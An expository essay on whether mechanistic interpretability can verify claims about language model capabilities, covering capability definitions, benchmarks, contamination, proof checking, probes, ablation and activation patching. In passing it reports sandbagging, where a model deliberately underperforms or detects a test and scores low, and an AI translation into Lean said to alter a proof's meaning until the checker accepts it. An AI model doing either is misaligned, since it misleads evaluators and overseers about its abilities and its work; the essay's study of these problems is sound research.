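# Whether mechanistic interpretability can verify claims about language model capabilities

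## What a claim about a model's capability says

A large language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers connected in layers, that continues text. Developers train it on vast quantities of writing until it predicts well what comes next, rather than writing its rules by hand. These models now answer questions, write software and prove theorems, so companies and governments want to know what each one can and cannot do. They mostly find out by behavioural evaluation, which means giving a model tasks and judging its outputs without looking inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead trace the network's internal computation and intervene on it to learn which parts cause a given behaviour. Whether that work can verify a claim about a capability depends first on what the claim means.

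The claim that a language model can add two-digit numbers has several possible meanings. It may mean that the model gets sums right, and not by luck. It may mean that the model will also get right the sums it has not been tested on. Or it may mean that the model works in a particular way, adding the units, carrying, and then adding the tens. The claim that a model cannot add needs its own evidence, because it means that no reasonable effort with prompts, tools or further training would get the model to add reliably.

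These claims need different evidence. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A tester who draws 200 of them at random and finds every answer right can be about 95% confident that the error rate over the whole set, with that prompt, is below 1.5%. This result provides good evidence for presence and for success on the untested pairs, but almost none about method, because a stored table of 8,100 answers would pass as easily as a carrying procedure. Three-digit problems would distinguish the two, because the table has no entries for them. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) builds on the same premise that evidence bears on a particular claim and that stronger claims need more of it.

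*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes Blockhead, a machine from a 1981 thought experiment by Ned Block that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table of prepared answers. Most philosophers deny that Blockhead is intelligent, although nothing in its replies reveals that they were looked up. Language models are not Blockheads, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But they do memorise some of that data, so how a model produces a given answer remains an open question.

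### The machine

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 handled "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this inconsistency largely explains why such models struggled with longer sums.

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. To answer "What is 23 + 34?", the network needs them to bring both numbers to the place where the answer will appear. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to what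 is already there. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the same vectors once the attention heads have added their part. Then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

if one leaves aside a rescaling step. Because the layers add to a running total, researchers can split the final state into contributions from individual components, which is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to this kind of study. After the last layer the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, a sampling rule picks a token, and the program appends it to the text and starts again.

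A model's parameters are the values that training adjusts. There are typically many billions of them, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input. A researcher can look at activations to see what a model is doing with 23 and 34, but would ultimately look at the parameters to explain why it does the same with every pair.

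In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more likely. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on examples of good responses and on human rankings of its answers.

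### Whether a model only predicts tokens

The fact that pretraining rewards next-token prediction does not show that a model does nothing else, or that it cannot really reason or add. Millière and Buckner call inferring this the redescription fallacy, and compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. A system can be correctly described as computing token probabilities and also, at a higher level, as reasoning or adding. To conclude that a model lacks a capability, one also needs evidence that a system made of such operations cannot implement it.

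In a later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner trace the fallacy to two mistakes. It overlooks fine-tuning, which optimises a model for things other than predicting text, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare fine-tuned models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers reworked it for play, adding colours and moulds. They contrast this with WD-40, which was designed to displace water. On their view, it remains a water displacer however many people use it to lubricate hinges, because its makers never reworked it for that purpose.

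That argument is about function, what a thing is for, rather than capability, what it can do. WD-40 does lubricate, as the three philosophers grant. Pretraining alone can enable a base model to translate when its prompt contains a few worked examples. So confusing the objective with the outcome seems the more serious mistake, and it would remain so even if nobody fine-tuned models.

Grzankowski and colleagues also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model does well on questions about the no-hitters of the 1970s and badly on how to whisk an egg. This is correct, but the obvious difference between the two models is their training data, and the example leaves open whether facts about the data could explain the difference in performance without any account of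 the mechanism.

Exposing the fallacy removes one bad argument that a capability is absent, but it doesn't show that the capability is present. Some arguments from design are better. For example, complexity theory gives provable limits on what transformers can compute under stated constraints, and those limits hold regardless of the training data.

### When a model "can"

If the training objective does not determine what a model can do, something else must make a claim about its capabilities true or false. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The idea comes from an old analysis of human ability, and most of the paper defines "trying" in a way that fits a language model.

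They first define "the model" as the core function, with its parameters, that turns a list of tokens into scores. Everything around it counts as background conditions: the software that cuts text into tokens, the sampling rule, the prompt, hidden instructions from the developer, tools, and content filters. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, but it fits the practice of evaluators, who vary these conditions while regarding the model as the same. When the surrounding software becomes elaborate enough, they would call the result a new model, and they treat a fine-tuned model as new too.

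The next choice is what counts as success. For addition, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs the sum, 57. The model's input is a prompt containing the query, and the same query can go into many differently worded prompts. The wording can change the result.

A single success or failure proves little about a model's capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will occasionally answer 57 when that is the correct sum, even though it cannot add. Failures can mislead too, because a model can have a capacity without showing it on a given occasion. Cognitive scientists call the underlying capacity competence and its display performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's mistaken beliefs because she misunderstands the question's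 wording. A model may likewise fail because of the format the tester demands.

Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners consider a model able to do a task if there are some background conditions under which it succeeds reliably. They think this definition is too broad. For example, if a prompt instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question, the model will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but only by coincidence. Their own definition therefore adds a condition. A model is able to do a task if there are background conditions under which, reliably across queries, its output succeeds whenever that output is best explained by the model's being directed at the task. "Trying" is shorthand for the clause about explanation and doesn't imply that the model has a will or a mind.

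They also supply a test for it. An output counts as directed at addition if it changes when the tester changes something relevant to the sum, and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. A model that is adding should change its answer when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when "What is" is replaced with "What is the sum of". The model told to say 57 fails the first check. A model told to name a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even when it happens to say 57. An evaluator following their protocol runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct.

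The distinction helps explain fine-tuned models that refuse harmful requests. On this account, the training makes a model try less often but mostly doesn't change what it would achieve if it tried. That fits the fact that clever prompts or a little retraining easily bring the behaviour back. But if no prompt could make the model try, many people would say that the capability was gone, even though "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem, which philosophers have long raised against the same analysis of human ability. Their possible amendment requires that some action practically available to the model, meaning one to which it gives appreciable probability, leads to success.

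The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. This makes capability a matter of degree but doesn't explain what "can" means. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) holds that a word such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from theoretical and measured relations to other capabilities, with no need to decide whether anything in the model corresponds to it. This approach may suit broad terms better than defining them by single tasks. For narrow tasks, the conditional analysis has the practical advantage of distinguishing a model that cannot add from one that is doing something else.

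The inventors of the behavioural test for trying list its limits. It cannot separate two capabilities that produce identical outputs under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input is a relevant change, so the second half of the test does not apply. And behaviour never fully determines which explanation of it is best. For these reasons, Harding and Sharadin allow conditions of success that apply to internal states, such as representing a certain property of the input or carrying out a certain kind of computation. The claim that a model "adds two-digit numbers by carrying" has such a condition, and the model could not meet it just by producing correct sums.

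Harding and Sharadin discuss a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries by having memorised them. He lacks the ability if he has memorised only those in the test, but they find it fair to say that he has it if he has memorised every Ming vase there is. By the same reasoning, a model that stores all 8,100 answers in a table can add two-digit numbers. It still cannot add in general, and the claim that it carries digits is false.

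### Looking inside

Checking a condition on a model's internal states takes more than access to their values. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals, such as activations, attention heads or parameters, and supports causal claims by intervention, for example by removing a component and seeing what changes in the output.

For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a good model prefers "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to read from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model's verbs then agreed less well with their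 subjects. Millière and Buckner take this as strong evidence that the model relies on the information the probe reads.

The part of the network that causes a behaviour is called a circuit, and describing a circuit does not by itself identify the procedure it carries out. Saying that a model carries the one when adding means that its internal states correspond to the steps of the schoolroom method, so that altering a state has the same effect as altering the matching step. According to Millière and Buckner, real circuits rarely match simple procedures exactly. A claim about method will often be only approximately true, and a set of rough rules may be the best description available.

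### Degrees of verification

In its weakest sense, "verify" means finding evidence that supports a claim. In a stronger sense, it means showing that the claim correctly predicts, at a stated rate, how the model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. In the strongest sense, it means proving that the claim holds for every input in a defined set.

Evidence from inside a network also comes in degrees. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts it into association, intervention and counterfactual, following a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For addition, a probe that reads from the activations whether a sum involves a carry would show association. Intervention would mean erasing that information across many sums and finding that the model gets the tens digit wrong. Counterfactual evidence would concern a single run, showing whether a model that answered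 62 to 27 + 35 would have answered 52 if the carry information had been missing.

Stronger causal evidence better supports a claim about method on the inputs examined, but does not necessarily show that the claim holds for other inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that researchers identified several of the field's best-known mechanisms by analysing single inputs, without proving that the mechanisms persist when the input changes slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers provable guarantees for circuits, but relies on verification software that remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

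Testing can sometimes prove a claim without looking inside the model, however. With one fixed prompt and no randomness in the sampling, a tester can run all 8,100 sums, and if every answer is right, the claim is proved for that prompt. Testing can't prove a claim that covers every way of wording the question, because nobody can list all the wordings.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because results depend heavily on the test examples and the prompt. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barez and colleagues argue that verifying that a model lacks a capability requires mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. But this is difficult too, since by their own account an analysis that finds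 one pathway may miss others that produce the same behaviour.

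## What tests of inputs and outputs can establish

Behavioural tests give their best evidence when a system produces something that it could not have copied and that others can check, such as a new theorem with a computer-checked proof.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones all run it. Since 1965 the standard method has taken on the order of $N \log N$ operations for a signal of $N$ samples, and mathematicians did not know whether the factor $\log N$ was necessary. As Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the new theorem concerns linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available, and the cost is the number of steps. If $C(N)$ is the lowest possible cost, then for any $\varepsilon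 > 0$, however small,

$$a\,N\sqrt{\log N}\;\le\;C(N)\;\le\;b_\varepsilon\,N(\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$$

where $a$ and $b_\varepsilon$ are constants. With a million samples, the old factor of $\log N$ comes to roughly 20, and the new one, its square root, to roughly 4.5.

The system is unlikely to have produced the proof by luck or copying. A program that picks tokens at random will occasionally answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it will not write a valid 41-page proof. There was also no earlier proof to copy. Previous lower bounds of $N \log N$ all relied on extra assumptions about the circuit. One from 1973, for instance, allowed no constant larger than one in absolute value. The paper credits online contributors with some smaller savings found earlier in the autumn, but none of these settled the question. One can conclude, without knowing anything about the network's internals, that OpenAI's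 system was able to prove this theorem.

However, claims that a model's solution is new need checking. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of those problems, objected that the model had only found solutions that were already in the literature, as Live in the Future (2026) recounts. The outputs were evidence that GPT-5 had a useful ability to search the literature, but not that it could solve open problems.

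### What a proof checker checks

OpenAI's formal proof is written in Lean, which has a small core program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The formal proof covers both bounds but leaves out a corollary about multiplying polynomials. Within a day, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt it on an Apple computer in about four hours and found no unfinished proofs or added axioms. As a control, Ikesan also tested a deliberately false version of the theorem, with an exponent of 1/3, and the software rejected it. Maier also reports that the formal statements match those in the paper.

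That last comparison matters because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way of writing this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean raises no error when the statement is defined, but it would reject any attempt to prove it. The opposite mistake would do more harm, because a statement that is accidentally too easy can have a valid proof.

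Sometimes it is easy to see that a paper claims more than its code proves. OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 of these whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, while its code proves an impressive but weaker corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. According to the release notes, as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of the results without formal proofs could have problems. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of those.

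Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a more sweeping objection in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the meaning until the checker accepts the result. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean version does not correspond to the written argument. This is a serious objection for mathematicians who want to trust the written argument, but it has less force against a claim about capability. If the formal statement is the right one, the Lean proof is itself a proof, and the system produced it. The mismatch would instead undermine the further claim that the system can write a sound proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

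### From one success to a success rate

A capability requires reliable success, which a single theorem cannot show. The October release comes closer to giving a success rate. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the results came from an internal model and that each took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 major open problems and reported results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of these results, about 234, as complete solutions, which is 6% of the problems attempted.

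Solving 6% of 4,000 problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve is extraordinary, but an accurate claim about the result includes the rate and the set of problems. "The model can solve open problems" is a poor summary because the model left 94% of these unsolved, so someone who picked one at random should not have expected a solution.

A proof checker also changes what a low rate means. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

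$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 1% chance $p$ of producing a correct proof on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k = 300$ independent attempts succeeds is about 95%. If Lean discards the failures automatically, the system looks like a reliable prover to its user. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the retries and the checker are background conditions, and the model has the capability under those conditions. A 1% success rate would be nearly useless for legal advice, because no program can pick out the good answers.

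Outsiders know little about the conditions in this case. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. The summaries show a little about how the model reached its results, and the finished proofs show less, since a proof shows why a theorem is true and need not follow the steps that led to its discovery.

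### Programs that agree on every test

Testing a model on addition can show that it computes the answers rather than looking them up, but not how it computes them. Three-digit sums would expose a model that had only stored the answers to two-digit ones, but not a model with a bigger table. With much larger numbers, no table would fit in the model. There are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of whole numbers below ten billion, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has less than a millionth of a bit of memory for each pair. If it gets a random sample of these sums right, it cannot be looking them up. The same reasoning applies to Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by finding every reply in a table. Block was asking what intelligence is, so it was enough for his purpose that the machine could exist in principle. But no model that somebody has actually built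 could store a complete table of conversations.

Ruling out a table still leaves many possible procedures, and outputs can distinguish some of them. A model that adds pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 might always get the last two digits right but put a 1 in front only when the tens digits add up to ten or more. For 56 + 44 the tens digits add up to 9, so the model misses the carry from the units and answers 00 instead of 100. This error occurs only when the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits to at least 10, which is the case for 450 of the 10,000 possible pairs. On randomly chosen sums the model would score about 95.5%, and a tester might mistake the errors for random slips. A tester who suspected the shortcut and tried only sums like 56 + 44 and 37 + 65 would see the model fail every time.

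Cognitive scientists prefer controlled stimuli, which are sets of test items that differ only in the respect under study. Results on these items show a pattern of errors rather than just an average score, and the pattern is evidence about the method used. But no choice of test items can distinguish two procedures that always give the same answers. For example, adding column by column gives the same sum as counting up from the larger number for every pair of numbers.

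### Contamination and altered questions

Most of what people want to know about language models concerns less tidy domains than addition, and there the usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Its best-known weakness is contamination, which occurs when the questions turn up in a model's training data. Suppose that a model has memorised a share $m$ of the questions and gets the others right at its true rate $p$. Its score will be

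$$m+(1-m)\,p$$

A model that can answer 60% of unfamiliar questions will score 70% on a test if it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the questions. On new questions of equal difficulty, it would score 60%. Testers therefore keep some questions secret or write new ones after a model's training has ended. An unsolved problem in mathematics is the extreme case of a new question, because nobody knew the answer when the model was trained.

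An easier check is to alter the old questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. A drop shows that the original score overstated how widely the model would succeed. It does not show the cause, because scores would fall in the same way whether the model had memorised the published wording or learned a method that works only for questions of a familiar form.

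Performance on a test can differ from competence at the task. The adder that ignores carries from the units performs well without being competent at addition in general. A model with a sound procedure may also score poorly because the format is awkward, or because it detects that it is being tested and underperforms. These misleadingly low scores mainly affect claims that a capability is absent. Because scores can mislead in either direction, evaluators cannot correct for the problem just by distrusting high scores or excusing low ones.

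### The dispute over theory of mind

Researchers encountered both kinds of error when they tested models for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent models could pass tests designed for children. In one story, a character called Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn. Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text.

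Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, replied within weeks by changing small details of the stories. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that she would believe the bag held chocolate. Ullman concluded that in this area failures on unusual cases should count for more than a good average score. His examples suggest that the model was following the usual pattern of such stories, in which the character is mistaken, but they cannot show that it never tracked beliefs.

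Kosinski's final study, published in 2024, largely answered the objection. He wrote 40 new tasks, each with eight scenarios. One scenario contained a false belief, three closely matched controls contained a true belief, and the other four were reversed versions of these. A model passed a task only if it answered all eight correctly, so a model that always predicted a false belief would score zero, and one that guessed between two answers would pass fewer than one task in 250. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

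In the same year James Strachan and colleagues gave models a wider set of tests and compared their results with those of 1,907 people. GPT-4 did poorly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered well. It had been drawing the right inference but not committing to an answer. Llama 2, a model from Meta, had outscored the human participants on the original faux pas test, but its success was illusory because it tended to say that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. The original scores alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, and further behavioural tests were enough to correct the ranking.

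The dispute narrowed because each side devised a test of its suspicion that the other could run. By the end of the dispute, the claim that these models could not pass false-belief tests could no longer be defended. Whether passing them amounts to having a theory of mind is a separate question that depends on what the tests measure.

### What a benchmark measures

Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. A construct is something a test is supposed to measure but nobody observes directly, such as reasoning ability. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Timo Freiesleben compares several accounts of what construct validity requires.

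The most demanding account of test validity is the psychologist Denny Borsboom's. On his causal account, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists inside the test-taker and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Mechanistic interpretability might one day supply evidence of this by finding structures in a network that cause its success on reasoning tests. Freiesleben thinks that current findings fall well short, since they mostly concern narrow matters such as addition or facts about Paris. He also rejects the view that nobody should speak of measuring a model's capabilities until researchers find such structures, and his reason is that people find this language useful for describing and predicting what models do. On a rival account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends only on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score.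 Freiesleben considers this account insufficient on its own because it gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" should mean for a language model.

Freiesleben's preferred approach goes back to a 1955 proposal by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who defined a construct by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations among abilities and test results. An evaluator would draw up the network before writing any benchmark. Freiesleben starts from a well-supported theory of human abilities, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has three levels. At the bottom are narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or judging a syllogism. Broad capabilities such as reasoning combine many of these tasks, and a general factor at the top explains why the broad capabilities tend to correlate. If a model continued number sequences very well but judged syllogisms no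 better than chance, the evaluator would have reason to doubt that the sequence test measured reasoning, or to revise the network.

Borsboom objects to such networks because psychologists can rarely identify a construct by its relations alone. Freiesleben replies that the networks in psychology are sparse because it is hard to give the same people a very large number of tests. Researchers can give a language model as many tests as they can write. A harder problem is that a theory of human abilities may not apply to language models at all. Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may look different. He would still start with the human one, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will expect what they would expect of a person.

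Kearns puts numbers on a related idea. If any one mathematics benchmark is unreliable, combining many should help, because their errors tend to cancel. This works only for errors that are independent. If each of $n$ benchmarks has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, and all of them share a further error with variance $\tau^2$, then the error of their average has variance

$$\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

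Adding benchmarks shrinks the second term but does not change $\tau^2$. Wrongly marked answers are mostly independent across benchmarks, but contamination may not be, because a developer who trains on one public collection of problems has probably trained on others too.

Researchers who want to recover capabilities from scores often use a latent factor model, a statistical method borrowed from intelligence testing. It treats the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ as

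$$s_{ij}=\sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,c_{ik}+e_{ij}$$

where $c_{ik}$ is the model's level of capability $k$, $\lambda_{jk}$ is how heavily the benchmark draws on that capability, and $e_{ij}$ is error. Only the scores are known, and the method estimates the rest from the way they vary together. Kearns found that when it is applied to language models, the dominant factor seems to be little more than a stand-in for the number of parameters. Bigger models do better at nearly everything, so a factor that tracks size will fit most of the scores without measuring reasoning or anything else in particular.

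To fix this, Kearns's thesis uses a model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with room for error in each score. This model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the ordinary factor model did. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method that relates performance to scale without allowing for measurement error. Those predictions are a real achievement for behavioural methods, because they concern tests that were not used in the estimate. But a factor describes how models in a population differ from one another, so two models could have the same estimated capability and reach their answers in quite different ways.

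### Measuring by the length of the task

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures something more concrete than reasoning. In a method that it published in March 2025, its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, that took them from a few seconds to many hours. They then set AI models the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a task takes a person, the curve can be written as

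$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $k$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With $k = 1$ and a horizon of one hour, a model would complete two thirds of half-hour tasks and one third of two-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The model itself may run for far less time. The horizon also does not show how long a task one could safely hand over to the model. The best model in METR's original study had a horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate, but only about a quarter of an hour at 80%. The horizons of the strongest models have since passed a full working day.

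Such progress makes the measurement harder. To locate a horizon of 20 hours, evaluators need both shorter and longer tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a week, and they have to find and pay people to do them. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon lies beyond the range of the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Some achievements cannot be placed on this scale, such as the proof of the Fourier theorem, because no person had ever proved it and so there is no human time to compare against.

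The choice of tasks also limits the measure. METR needs tasks it can score consistently, so it favours those with a clear goal and an automatic check. Much professional work has neither, and a time horizon estimated on well-specified software problems may not carry over to a job that depends on unclear instructions or other people's cooperation. Testing whether it does would require new tasks and a fair way to grade them.

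## How researchers trace and test a model's internal computation

When two procedures always give the same answers, researchers can tell them apart only by examining the network's activations between input and output. At a minimum, researchers can establish what information an activation contains.

### Reading information with probes

To build a probe for grammatical number, researchers run the model on many sentences, save its activation at one layer, and label each sentence as singular or plural. A linear probe, the simplest kind, learns from these examples to estimate

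$$P(\text{plural})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If a linear probe does well on new sentences, a weighted sum is enough to extract the information.

However, a high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the model represents. Activations usually reveal which word the model is processing, so a flexible enough probe could memorise the right label for each word. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random but fixed tag, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated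 to grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising them.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe can memorise almost any labelling of words, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

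*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. If it did, the probe should learn the task equally well from any activations. The paper's own method appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although a different test had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore seems to be a warning sign rather than proof that a probe has memorised its answers.

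Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state comes. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

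Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is available. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made when its block letters are thrown into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might manage this, but it would not follow that the pond represents the word.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether very small transformers trained on nested brackets, such as ([{}]), use the information that probes can decode from them. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could decode the depth, which is the number of brackets open at that point. But when the researchers erased the directions that the depth probe relied on, accuracy on the harder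 versions of the task did not fall. When they instead blocked the model's attention to the matching open bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position. Further interventions suggested that depth does help to direct the attention, but the probe alone could not have shown that the model barely needs the directions the probe relied on.

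### Removing a component

Erasing a direction and blocking an attention link are both forms of ablation, which tests whether a model's behaviour depends on a particular component. Researchers remove the component, run the model on the same prompts and measure how far performance falls.

When researchers ablate a component, the result depends on what they replace its output with. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which can damage the model even if the component carries no information about the task. For example, the component might output roughly 5 on every prompt, and later layers might rely on that constant. Mean ablation avoids this problem by substituting the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes the variation between prompts but preserves the constant.

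The reference set determines what the ablation removes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One name appears twice in every such sentence, and the model needs that repetition to choose the other name. An average over these sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so the researchers averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

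If performance falls when researchers disable a component, the component contributes something, but the fall does not show what. A component that detects a text's language, for example, would matter for almost any task. An unchanged score does not prove that a component is irrelevant either, because other components may compensate. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the right name to the output only when the usual heads are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that backups seem to make up for only part of the loss, about 70% in one study, so the original component's effect usually remains visible.

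### Copying an activation between runs

Activation patching is more specific than ablation because researchers choose which piece of information to change. They need two prompts that differ in one respect. For subject-verb agreement, the clean prompt could be "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt "The key to the cabinet". The model should continue the clean prompt with "are" and the corrupted one with "is". A convenient measure is the difference between the model's logits, its raw scores for the two tokens:

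$$s=\text{logit}(\text{are})-\text{logit}(\text{is})$$

The experiment takes three runs. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. Suppose that $s=3.0$, which makes "are" about 20 times as probable as "is".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. Suppose that $s=-2.0$, which makes "is" about seven times as probable as "are".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head with the value saved from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual. Suppose that $s=1.5$, so that the model now prefers "are".

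Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the effect as follows:

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{1.5-(-2.0)}{3.0-(-2.0)}=\frac{3.5}{5.0}=0.7$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Here, patching one head's output recovers 70% of the difference in score between the prompts. Researchers repeat the third run for every head, or every layer and position, to map where the model carries the information. The values need not add up to 1, because several components may pass on the same information.

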